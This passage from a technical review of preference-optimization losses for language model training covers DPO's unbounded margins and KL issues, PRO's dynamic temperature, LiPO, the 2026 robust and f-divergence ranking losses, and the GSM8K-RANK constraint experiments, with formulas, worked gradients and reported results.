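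|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.616 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.80 | 0.292 |
| 0.001 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.999 | 0.023 |

The last model has by far the lowest loss, although it is 400 times less likely than the reference model to give the preferred response. Cho and colleagues draw a contour map of the loss for the same reference probabilities. The loss is lowest along the edge where the probability of the dispreferred response is close to zero, whatever the probability of the preferred response.

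The listwise loss behaves the same way. It approaches zero as each response's lead over every lower-ranked response grows without limit. This can happen even if the probabilities of all the responses fall, as long as those of lower-ranked responses fall faster.

A dataset with many pairs doesn't necessarily help. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) analyze a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that minimizing the DPO loss then drives every pair's ratio to infinity, for any β above zero. A model reaches this limit by giving all dispreferred responses zero probability and each preferred response any probability above zero, so it may place nearly all its probability on text that never appeared in the data. In their account, β can only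 slow the approach to this limit.

Disagreement among labelers would restore a finite minimum, but Fisch and colleagues argue that practical datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair, while the model has billions of parameters. Their assumption of separate parameters is still strong, because lowering one response's probability in a real network also changes the probabilities of others. Training also ends after a limited number of steps, and the proof gives little indication of how close a given run will get to the limit it describes.

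Some theoretical work rules the problem out by assumption. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which gives statistical guarantees for pairs and full rankings, considers only models whose log-ratios are finite and assumes that one of these models attains the minimum.

### What happens to the KL penalty

The RLHF objective limits how far probabilities can fall, as long as the rewards are bounded. In the formula for P\*, a response's probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. In the first table R is 0.2, so with β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of 7.4. DPO is derived from the same objective and has the same β, but it keeps neither of the two things that produce this limit.

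Without a separate reward model, DPO loses a way to keep rewards bounded. If every recorded judgment of a pair favors the same response, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data best when the reward difference is infinite, and an infinite difference outweighs any finite penalty for moving away from the reference model. A separate reward model trained on the same data could overfit in the same way, but developers can regularize and inspect it before they train the language model, and the KL penalty then works against finite rewards. Fisch and colleagues make this argument for bringing back explicit reward models.

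The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the model's own responses, so computing it requires responses that the model writes as it trains. DPO evaluates log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset. Suppose the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2 and the dispreferred one 0.01. If the remaining 0.79 is spread over the other responses in the same proportions as under the reference model, the KL divergence is 0.20. If it all goes to one gibberish response to which the reference model gave a probability of 10⁻¹², the divergence is 21.5. PPO's penalty would be much larger in the second case, but the DPO loss is the same in both.

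Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal model only under a condition they call global coverage. This means that, for some fixed number C, no model under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. Without global coverage, a model trained with DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. RLHF needs the condition only for models within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because it measures and penalizes that divergence on fresh samples. A standard language model gives every token some probability, so the divergence is infinite only in the limit, but as the gibberish example shows, it can be very large without affecting the loss.

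Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization, keeps the DPO loss on the preference pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabeled responses sampled from the model. On Reddit summaries, Song and colleagues report a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence than with DPO. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) splits the DPO loss into parts and reaches a similar diagnosis. It attributes the undetermined probabilities to an oversimplified regularizer, the part meant to limit how far the model moves. The complete regularizer would determine them, but computing it exactly requires going through every possible response, so the method approximates it.

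### The 2023 tests against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO most directly on film reviews. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. In 22 training runs with different methods and settings, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained with the classifier's reward. The DPO loss sets no limit on the divergence, but on this task it produced high rewards while the divergence was still low.

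The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated text is.

| Test of summaries | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, win rate against human summaries, temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, same comparison, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
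| News articles, same comparison, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

Neither model had trained on news articles. On Reddit posts, PPO's quality fell sharply at high temperatures, while DPO's held up better. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference depended on the prompt. It chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% when it asked only which summary covered the important points better.

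For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred responses in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model rated highest. The researchers used this best-of-128 method as a rough stand-in for PPO, because they found no setting in which a publicly available PPO model outperformed the base Pythia model.

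The tests support the claim that DPO could match PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, with much less computation. They don't show that DPO is better in general, and Cho and colleagues cite three later studies in which it did worse than conventional RLHF. Song and colleagues also cite work favoring online methods, and offer the coverage condition as one explanation for these results.

### Training without the sigmoid weight

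Rafailov and colleagues remark that a naive version of DPO without the sigmoid weight "can cause the language model to degenerate". Their evidence, in an appendix, comes from a baseline called unlikelihood, which maximizes log P(y⁺ | x) and minimizes log P(y⁻ | x), with an optional coefficient on the second term. On summarization prompts, the baseline model produced long strings of the word "when". They believed the cause was "unconstrained likelihood minimization" and left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons.

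With a coefficient of 1, this baseline has DPO's gradient without the weight. Its loss is −m plus a constant, so its slope is the same at every margin m. DPO's loss is also nearly linear when βm is close to zero, where log(1 + exp(−βm)) is approximately 0.69 − βm/2. Lowering β widens the range of margins where this holds, which makes DPO more like the baseline that failed.

DPO's own models, trained with β at 0.1 in most experiments and 0.5 for Reddit summaries, did not collapse in this way. Over a summary of several dozen tokens, margins can become wide enough for the sigmoid to matter. The appendix therefore supports the claim that the weight helps prevent collapse on summarization, but it shows sample outputs from one baseline, not runs in which only the weight changed. It also doesn't show how much weakening is enough.

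### DPO in current post-training

DPO moved quickly from small experiments to large models. In 2024, Fisch and colleagues named OLMo and Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, as large projects that had chosen it for post-training. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed DPO beside RLHF as a standard method for instruction-tuned models.

DPO now shares post-training with a newer kind of reinforcement learning. In mathematics and code, a program can check whether an answer is right, which Wang and colleagues describe as a stronger training signal than human judgments. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned from such checks. DPO can't use them directly because it learns only from preferences, whereas reinforcement learning accepts any reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, considers this DPO's main downside. Developers can still turn correct and incorrect answers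 into preference pairs. Wang and colleagues class iterative DPO as an on-policy method, which means it learns from the model's own recent responses.

Developers sometimes combine the DPO loss with another loss. Blume and colleagues, working with Amazon Prime Video, trained video-captioning models with β = 0.3 and added a next-token prediction loss with a weight of 0.1. They used this extra loss in both pairwise and listwise DPO to prevent what they call generation collapse.

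## PRO: one loss for a ranking of any length

Song, Yu and colleagues introduced PRO in June 2023, independently of DPO, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, which the AAAI conference published in 2024. From the start, PRO included the likelihood term that Blume and colleagues added to DPO. RRHF and standard DPO compare two responses at a time, whereas PRO compares one response with everything ranked below it. It starts with the best response, then removes it from the list and repeats with the next best until one response is left.

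### The loss

PRO scores a response as RRHF does, by its average log-probability per token, and needs no reference model. For n responses ranked from best to worst, with scores s₁ to sₙ, the basic loss is

L_rank = sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of −log( exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s_k₊₁) + … + exp(s_n)) )

L = L_rank + α × NLL of the best response

PRO's ranking term is the Plackett–Luce loss with the model's own scores in place of hidden qualities. Song and colleagues derived it by extending the Bradley–Terry formula from one competitor to many, and noted its resemblance to Plackett–Luce afterwards.

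The second term is SFT on the top response, added to keep the replies fluent. Its weight α (β in the original paper) is 0.05(n − 1)², which gives 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five.

### The dynamic temperature

The basic loss takes no account of how much worse each lower response is. If the second response is nearly as good as the best and the last one is terrible, both count simply as worse. Song and colleagues wanted a light penalty for the near-tie and a heavy one for the bad response, so they brought in the numerical rewards from a reward model. They divide each score by a temperature, which is 1 divided by the reward gap. This is the same as multiplying the score by the gap. With r for the rewards, the contrast for response k becomes

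L_k = −log( exp(D_k s_k) / (exp(D_k s_k) + sum over i > k of exp(d_ki s_i)) )

d_ki = r_k − r_i

D_k = r_k − r_n

Each lower response has its own gap d_ki. The top response in the contrast has no gap to itself, so PRO assigns it the largest one, D_k, which is the gap between it and the last response in the list.

The usual description of this design is that a larger reward gap brings a larger penalty. Song and colleagues give it themselves, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* likewise explains that the temperature scales the probability gap to the reward difference and so stabilizes training. (The survey prints the two rewards in the opposite order, which makes every temperature negative. Code written from that formula would train a pair backwards.)

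The gradient shows when the description is right. Let p_i be the share of response i in the denominator, so that the shares add up to 1. Differentiating L_k gives the gradient weights:

upward weight on response k = D_k (1 − p_k)

downward weight on response i = d_ki p_i

The gap appears twice in the downward weight, as the factor d_ki and inside the share p_i. A larger gap raises the weight through the factor but lowers it through the share, because scores are negative and multiplying a score by a larger gap makes the share smaller.

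### One step in numbers

Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0 and scores of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2. The table shows the contrast between the best response and the other two.

| | Best | Near-tie | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Score | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Gap that multiplies the score | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Gap × score | −3.00 | −0.55 | −3.60 |
| Exponential | 0.050 | 0.577 | 0.027 |
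| Share p | 0.076 | 0.882 | 0.042 |
| Push | 2.77 up | 0.44 down | 0.13 down |

The near-tie gets more than three times the downward push of the worst response, although its reward gap is only one-sixth as large. So a larger gap does not always bring a larger penalty. Among lower responses with the same score −a, the push is proportional to d × exp(−ad), where d is the reward gap. It rises until the gap reaches 1/a and then falls. For a score of −1.2, the peak is at a gap of 0.83, and a gap of 3 gets slightly less push than a gap of 0.1. The usual description holds if the reward model's gaps are mostly well under 1, but fails if they run to several points.

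In the second contrast, the near-tie leads and only the worst response is below it. Both have a gap of 2.5, and the contrast pushes the near-tie up and the worst response down, each with a strength of 1.09. Adding the two contrasts gives the total effect of the ranking term.

| Total push | Best | Near-tie | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the temperature | 2.77 up | 0.65 up | 1.22 down |
| Without the temperature | 0.63 up | 0.14 up | 0.78 down |

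Over the whole step, only the worst response receives a net push down, as the designers intended, but this would also happen without the temperature. The temperature mainly changes the balance between upward and downward pushes here. Without it, they cancel exactly (0.63 + 0.14 up against 0.78 down, with the difference due to rounding), whereas with it the upward pushes total 3.43 and the downward push is 1.22.

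This imbalance is built into the formula. The upward weight uses the largest gap and the downward weights use gaps no larger than that, so in any contrast the push up is at least as strong as all the pushes down combined. As a result, the loss now depends on the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. If all three scores in the example fall by 1, the basic loss stays the same, but the loss of the best response's contrast rises from 2.58 to 4.96.

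The temperature thus resists a joint fall in all the scores, but it sets no lower limit on the worst response's score. Lowering that score always reduces the ranking loss, though by less and less as the score drops. Oddly, the temperature also sets a demanding target for the best response against one that the reward model rates almost as highly. If we ignore the worst response, the best one reaches even odds against this near-tie only when 3s₁ equals 0.5s₂. With the near-tie at −1.1, the best response would need a score of −0.18, an average token probability of about 0.83.

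With two responses, the imbalance disappears because both scores use the same reward gap d. PRO then reduces to log(1 + exp(−dm)), where m is the margin. This is DPO's logistic loss with d in place of β and per-token averages as scores. Both responses get the weight dσ(−dm), which increases with the gap only while dm is below about 1.28. At a margin of 1, a gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.27 and a gap of 3 gives 0.14. For a pair, only the SFT term depends on the level of the scores.

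*CLHA* (2024), a later contrastive method, handles near-ties by using the rewards to filter out pairs that need no further optimization. It also warns that widening the likelihood gap without constraint can make a model focus so much on preferences that its sentences become less fluent.

### The 2023 experiments

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 161,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They ranked the training responses with one reward model and graded the results with another, which reduces the risk of giving a model high scores for exploiting flaws in the reward model used to train it. They also checked text quality with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a reference text. To get longer rankings, they added responses from other language models and ranked them with the training reward model.

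The table gives the average reward, with BLEU in brackets. Higher is better for both.

| Responses per prompt | SFT on the best | RRHF | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | 48.83 (21.80) | 52.25 (20.91) | 52.75 (22.62) | 55.35 (21.54) |
| With one from Alpaca | 57.66 (23.70) | 55.39 (21.02) | 59.27 (22.98) | 58.72 (22.11) |
| With one from ChatGPT | 63.83 (22.45) | 63.12 (20.86) | 64.10 (22.35) | 67.97 (23.07) |

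On the original pairs, PRO's reward was 6.52 points above SFT's, 3.10 above RRHF's and 2.60 above DPO's. The lead over DPO came mostly from the harmlessness prompts, where PRO scored 62.96 and DPO 54.43. PRO scored lower than DPO on one of the three helpfulness subsets, with 48.51 against 50.13. Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it depends largely on tone and politeness, while helpful answers require knowledge that a small model lacks.

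DPO earned more reward than PRO when the third response came from Alpaca, contrary to the caption's claim that PRO beat every fine-tuned baseline. The RLHF baseline scored only 48.93 on the original pairs, barely above SFT, so PRO's lead over it is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

PRO's higher reward sometimes came with a lower BLEU score. On the harmlessness prompts, its reward was 7 points higher than SFT's, but its BLEU was 12.05 compared with SFT's 15.07. BLEU is a crude measure, since a reply that improves on the reference also overlaps with it less. But when the list included a ChatGPT response, PRO beat SFT, RRHF and DPO on both reward and BLEU.

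Human judges compared responses from PRO, trained on the original pairs, with the preferred responses in the dataset. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. With GPT-4 as the judge, PRO won 55% and lost 41%. The human result is effectively a draw, although Song and colleagues read both results as support for PRO. Every human percentage for a subset is a multiple of five, which suggests a small sample.

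### Do longer rankings help?

Song and colleagues argue mainly that more responses per prompt give the model more to learn from. They also tested four ways of extending the lists to five responses. Reward rose steadily as they added ChatGPT's responses, but with Alpaca's, most of the gain came from the first extra response. Variety also seemed to matter, since at length four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They conclude that bad examples help the model learn what to avoid.

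But these comparisons change several things at once. A longer list can contain a better top response, which also helps SFT. Adding a ChatGPT response to the original pair raised PRO's reward by 12.6 points and that of SFT on the best response by 15.0, so PRO's lead shrank from 6.5 points to 4.1. The weight of PRO's SFT term also grows with the length of the list, and is 16 times larger for five responses than for two.

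A cleaner test keeps the lists the same but removes every contrast except the one between the best response and the rest. This lowered the reward from 58.72 to 58.11 with Alpaca's responses and from 67.97 to 67.75 with ChatGPT's. Ranking the responses below the best one therefore contributed little in lists of three, where it adds only one comparison. Blume and colleagues found a similarly small gain from ranking the captions below the best one in their caption chains.

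Song and colleagues also let the model add its own responses to the lists during training. In a naive version, the model overfitted the reward model, so they did not let its new responses rank first. With this rule, the reward fell slightly on two of the three datasets and rose by 0.4 points on the third, which contained ChatGPT's responses.

### Removing the SFT term and the temperature

The ablation gives the most useful evidence on score constraints. Song and colleagues removed the SFT term, the temperature, or both, and again measured reward and BLEU.

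| Version of PRO | Original pairs | With Alpaca | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 55.35 (21.54) | 58.72 (22.11) | 67.97 (23.07) |
| Without the temperature | 55.04 (21.41) | 58.40 (21.34) | 68.40 (22.98) |
| Without the SFT term | 53.25 (9.85) | 59.71 (18.29) | 67.84 (21.84) |
| Without either | 46.17 (5.14) | 32.33 (2.05) | 43.16 (6.25) |

When the loss included the SFT term, the temperature made almost no difference, and on the ChatGPT data the model did slightly better without the temperature. When the model was trained on the basic ranking loss alone, with neither the SFT term nor the temperature, BLEU collapsed and the reward fell below that of plain SFT on every dataset.

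Song and colleagues attribute this to near-ties. They say the temperature keeps the loss from penalizing responses that are almost as good as the best one, and the SFT term has a similar effect because it gives more weight to the best response. The gradient suggests another explanation. Nothing in the basic loss stops all the scores from falling, while the SFT term and, in lists of three or more, the temperature both add a net upward push. This would explain why removing the SFT term alone lowered BLEU by 11.7 points on pairs, where the temperature cannot create a net upward push, but by only 3.8 and 1.2 points on the lists of three. The lists also contained other responses, so the comparison is weak evidence at best, and the paper does not report how the log-probabilities moved.

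The damage from removing the SFT term can be missed by looking only at reward. For training on the original pairs, removing the term raised the reward on harmlessness prompts from 62.96 to 67.20 but lowered BLEU from 12.05 to 6.94.

The GSM8K-RANK experiment later removed the temperature from PRO and tested explicit constraints on the basic loss.

### LiPO and the problem of near-ties

Search engine researchers have long worked on the same task of learning an order from ranked lists. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) used their work to compare losses for language models. They point out that the plain Plackett–Luce loss treats a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. They make the same criticism of PRO, but it applies only to the basic version, because the temperature in the full version depends on the size of the reward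 gaps.

Their own loss, LiPO-λ, starts from DPO's logistic loss on every pair in the list and multiplies each pair by a weight:

weight of pair (i, j) = |2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j| × |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|

Here ψ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and τ is the response's position when the current model ranks the list. Suppose the labels are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the model has the order right. The pair of best and second-best responses then gets a weight of 0.07, while the pair of best and worst gets 0.57. For given positions, a larger difference in quality always gives a larger weight. PRO's temperature was meant to achieve this but doesn't guarantee it. Because the weight multiplies the loss from outside the exponentials, it can't reduce its own effect through them.

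Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, on lists of eight responses. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a larger Google model, chose the trained model's output over the reference answer.

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The Plackett–Luce version did no better than DPO trained on all pairs from the same lists, so treating the ranking as a single event brought no benefit here. LiPO-λ had a small lead over both. Human raters compared summaries from all three models and chose LiPO-λ's as the best 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO's and 16% for Plackett–Luce DPO's. On dialogue the lead was smaller, at 27% against 20% for each of the others.

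Liu and colleagues label the Plackett–Luce row "DPO_PL (PRO)", but the method in that row uses scores relative to a reference model and has neither PRO's temperature nor its SFT term. The comparison therefore doesn't test PRO as Song and colleagues trained it. LiPO-λ doesn't limit dispreferred scores either. It weights the pairs differently, but each pair's logistic loss still depends only on the margin.

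### Ranked losses in 2026

Two losses from 2026 change what happens as a dispreferred score falls. Wu and colleagues, whose listwise work supplied the Plackett–Luce formula earlier, designed theirs for unreliable rankings. It mixes the loss for the given ranking with the loss for the worst possible one:

L_robust = (1 − ρ) L(given ranking) + ρ L(worst ranking)

The worst ranking is the one that is least likely under the current model. Wu and colleagues prove that sorting the responses from lowest to highest score gives this ranking, so there is no need to check every possible order.

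For a pair in the right order, the worst ranking is the reverse, and the loss reaches its minimum when σ(m) = 1 − ρ, where m is the margin multiplied by β. With ρ = 0.05, the minimum is at m = 2.94, and beyond that point training pushes the dispreferred response back up. In longer lists, the worst-case term also grows without limit as the scores spread apart, which keeps the gaps finite, but all the scores can still fall together.

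The ranked f-divergence losses of Haldar and colleagues treat each response separately instead of comparing scores within a list. An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, here the distributions of higher- and lower-ranked responses. Different divergences give different losses, and two worked best. With g for DPO's score multiplied by β, they take these forms for a pair:

Total variation: ½ (σ(g⁻) − σ(g⁺))

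Reverse KL: exp(−g⁺) + g⁻

The table shows how strongly the loss pushes g⁻ down as g⁻ falls and the preferred response's score stays at zero. A negative number means the loss pushes g⁻ back up.

| Loss | g⁻ = −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Robust version, ρ = 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.032 | −0.050 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
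| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total variation loss levels off as the dispreferred score falls, whatever the preferred score is. With Plackett–Luce DPO, the downward push on the dispreferred score fades only as the margin grows, so it stays strong if both scores fall together. With reverse KL, that push never weakens, and the loss has no minimum with respect to the lowest-ranked response's score. Reverse KL does protect the preferred response, because its upward push, exp(−g⁺), grows from 1 to about 55 as the preferred score falls from 0 to −4. Total variation's upward push fades when the preferred score has fallen far, so it does little to raise that score again.

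Wu and colleagues tested how well their models ranked four held-out responses, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. With clean training data, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.362 with the ordinary listwise loss and 0.347 with the robust one at ρ = 0.05. When they corrupted every training ranking by moving a worse response to the top, the ordinary loss scored 0.103 and the robust one 0.146. At ρ = 0.10 the robust loss did worse than the ordinary one in both cases, so its benefit depends on the choice of ρ. These tests measure resistance to wrong labels, not whether a finite margin keeps good responses likely.

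Haldar and colleagues trained base models on 1,675 ranked lists of five responses and had GPT-4.1 mini compare the trained models' answers with those of the original base models.

| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 56.5% | 48.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| Total variation | 81.2% | 55.3% | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| Reverse KL | 70.1% | 51.2% | 69.1% | 88.3% |

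Both new losses beat Plackett–Luce DPO on all four models, although only total variation pushes a dispreferred response down less as its score falls. Total variation did better on three models and reverse KL on one. Because the two losses also treat preferred responses differently, the results can't isolate the effect of reducing that push. The win rates are not corrected for length, and the comparison again omits PRO's temperature and SFT term.

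## The GSM8K-RANK experiment: ranking losses with and without a constraint

In September 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues argued that RRHF, DPO and PRO are flawed because none of them limits how far training can lower the score of a dispreferred response. They tested RRHF and PRO on ranked solutions to school maths problems in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved fewer problems after training with either loss than after plain SFT. When the researchers added a constraint to stop scores being pushed down this way, both losses beat SFT. This is good evidence that lowering these scores without limit hurt performance in this setting, but weaker evidence that a constrained ranking loss is better than fine-tuning on good solutions.

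### Why wrong solutions make poor targets

The researchers found that models fine-tuned on worked solutions often score bad solutions above good ones. Their remedy, Alignment Fine-Tuning (AFT), samples several solutions to each problem from the fine-tuned model and adds a ranking loss to SFT. The dispreferred responses therefore come from the model itself, and after SFT most of its responses are sensible even when the answer is wrong.

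Lowering the score of a wrong solution also penalizes its correct steps, as one of the paper's examples shows. Kate has 3 boxes of 64 crayons, melts 8 crayons into each "muffin" and sells the muffins for $1.50 each. Her 192 crayons make 24 muffins, which earn $36. The model trained with SFT correctly calculated 3 × 64 = 192, but then added 8 to get 200 muffins and answered $300. Only one of its three steps is wrong. Because a solution's score is an average over its tokens, a loss that lowers the score pushes down "3 × 64 = 192" as hard as "8 + 192 = 200". A correct solution in the same list can cancel some of this push, but only where the two solutions phrase a step in similar words.

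Wang, Li and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of such text without limit damages the model's basic ability to write. When they trained a model with their own ranking loss and no constraint, it multiplied 3 boxes by 8 pieces in the crayon problem, then kept repeating fragments such as "1.50 / 24 pieces".

### The dataset and the baselines

To build GSM8K-RANK, the researchers took 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set and generated eight solutions to each. ChatGPT compared every solution with the reference answer and rated it from 1 to 10, with instructions to deduct a point for each wrong step. It rated each solution three times, and the researchers ranked the solutions by their average rating. They checked 20 examples by hand and found that the ratings agreed well with human judgment.

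The GSM8K-RANK experiment trained four models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and LLaMA 2, and tested them on 919 GSM8K problems. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds. Every ranking loss was used together with SFT on the reference solutions.

The accuracies are low partly because the training set is small. LLaMA-7B reached 36.5% after SFT on all 7,473 training problems, and 20.8% after SFT on the 1,000 problems in GSM8K-RANK. The models are also old, and far weaker at these problems than the much smaller Qwen3 model that Hiss and colleagues started with.

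The most important baseline is rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). It samples several solutions to each problem, keeps those with the correct answer, adds them to the reference solutions and runs SFT on the combined set. RFT never trains the model to make a solution less likely, so it shows how much a model gains from the good samples alone.

### The detached constraint

Without a constraint, AFT's ranking loss is

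L = log(1 + sum over all pairs of exp(s_worse − s_better))

where s is the log-probability per token, as in RRHF and PRO. For a single pair, this is the logistic loss on the margin m, with the gradient weights

w⁺ = w⁻ = exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = σ(−m)

Half of this push always goes into lowering the dispreferred score.

The detached constraint removes that half. It replaces the dispreferred score with D(s_worse), which has the same value but which the training code treats as a constant:

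L = log(1 + sum over all pairs of exp(D(s_worse) − s_better))

w⁺ = σ(−m), w⁻ = 0

The loss can now fall only if the preferred score rises. Dispreferred scores can still drop as a side effect, but the loss no longer directly lowers them. The same change works for PRO and for RRHF, whose ranking term becomes the sum of max(0, D(s_worse) − s_better).

The remaining update is a weighted form of SFT. The gradient ∇s⁺ is the SFT gradient divided by length, and the dispreferred response only helps to set its weight. The weight is large if the model still scores worse solutions above the preferred one and small if the preferred one already scores highest.

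### The boundary constraint

The boundary constraint keeps some downward push but reverses it when the dispreferred score has fallen far enough. For one pair, Wang, Li and colleagues add a second exponential:

L = log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺) + exp(T − s⁻))

The new term grows as s⁻ falls, so it pushes the dispreferred score up. Differentiating with T held constant gives the weights

w⁺ = exp(s⁻ − s⁺) / N

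w⁻ = (exp(s⁻ − s⁺) − exp(T − s⁻)) / N

where N is the whole expression inside the logarithm. The dispreferred score gets no push when the two exponentials are equal, which happens at s⁻ = (s⁺ + T)/2. To put this point at a distance b below the preferred score, T must equal s⁺ − 2b.

With a preferred score of −0.4 and b = 0.15, the boundary is −0.55 and T is −0.7. For a dispreferred score of −0.5, above the boundary, the exponentials are 0.905 and 0.819. The coefficient on the score is −0.086, so the loss pushes the score down. For a dispreferred score of −0.7, below the boundary, the exponentials are 0.741 and 1. The coefficient is +0.259, so the loss pushes the score up. Dividing by N, which is about 2.7 in both cases, gives the weights in the third row of this table.

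| | Preferred, with s⁻ = −0.5 | Dispreferred, with s⁻ = −0.5 | Preferred, with s⁻ = −0.7 | Dispreferred, with s⁻ = −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.48 up | 0.48 down | 0.43 up | 0.43 down |
| Detached | 0.48 up | 0 | 0.43 up | 0 |
| Boundary, T constant | 0.33 up | 0.03 down | 0.27 up | 0.09 up |
| Boundary, gradient through T | 0.03 up | 0.03 down | 0.09 down | 0.09 up |

The last row shows a trap. T depends on the preferred score, and training code follows every path from the parameters to the loss unless the programmer blocks it. If the gradient also flows through T, we can substitute T = s⁺ − 2b and write the loss as

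L = log(1 + exp(−m) + exp(m − 2b))

This loss depends only on the margin. Its slope is zero when −m = m − 2b, so its minimum is at m = b. Training therefore moves the margin toward b, much as IPO's squared loss moves it toward 1. When the margin exceeds b, the loss pulls the preferred score down and pushes the dispreferred one up. It limits the gap between the scores but not their level, so scores of −0.4 and −0.55 give the same loss as scores of −5.4 and −5.55.

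With T constant, the preferred response always gets an upward push, even at the boundary, where its weight is 0.32. This push is always larger than any downward push on the dispreferred response. The two versions have the same written formula, but only the one with a detached T matches the published derivation.

The researchers chose b on a validation set. On GSM8K-RANK, the best value was 0.05 for LLaMA-7B and 0.15 for the other three models. These distances are averages per token, so even small values allow large differences between whole solutions. With b = 0.05, a 100-token solution can become about 150 times less likely than a preferred solution of the same length before the loss pushes it back up. With b = 0.15, the factor is over 3 million. When the researchers varied b from −0.8 to 0.8, accuracy first rose and then fell. They list the need to tune b as a limitation.

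### Results on four models

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after training on GSM8K-RANK.

| Training | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.82 | 24.12 | 24.08 | 30.28 | 24.83 |
| RFT | 25.09 | 28.21 | 28.25 | 34.53 | 29.02 |
| SFT with RRHF | 7.51 | 9.92 | 9.21 | 13.35 | 10.00 |
| SFT with PRO | 18.73 | 20.34 | 21.40 | 23.55 | 21.00 |
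| SFT with AFT, boundary constraint | 26.08 | 28.97 | 29.05 | 35.48 | 29.90 |

RRHF reduced all four models' accuracy by more than half. PRO also reduced it for all four, but by less. These drops are far larger than the variation between runs, so chance can't explain them.

The researchers then added the detached constraint to RRHF and PRO on LLaMA-7B. They also measured ranking accuracy and perplexity on newly sampled solutions to the training problems. Ranking accuracy is how often the model scores a correct solution above a wrong one. Perplexity measures how unlikely the correct solutions are under the trained model, whereas the RRHF experiments computed it with GPT-2. A perplexity of 1.60 corresponds to an average token probability of 0.63, and one of 7.81 to 0.13.

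| Loss added to SFT | Problems solved | Ranking accuracy | Perplexity of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.82% | 68.7% | 1.60 |
| RRHF | 7.51% | 87.4% | 1.80 |
| RRHF, detached | 25.53% | 79.9% | 1.35 |
| PRO | 18.73% | 86.6% | 2.34 |
| PRO, detached | 25.82% | 80.3% | 1.45 |
| AFT, no constraint | 7.03% | 88.9% | 7.81 |
| AFT, boundary constraint | 26.08% | 81.4% | 1.37 |

All three unconstrained losses raised ranking accuracy from 69% to between 87% and 89%, higher than any constrained loss did, but the models became worse at solving problems. A model can learn to tell good solutions from bad ones while losing the ability to write good ones. BRIO had already reported this effect in a summarization model trained without SFT.

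Compared with SFT alone, the unconstrained losses ranked correct solutions better but also made them less likely, a pattern called likelihood displacement. The constrained losses made correct solutions more likely than SFT did.

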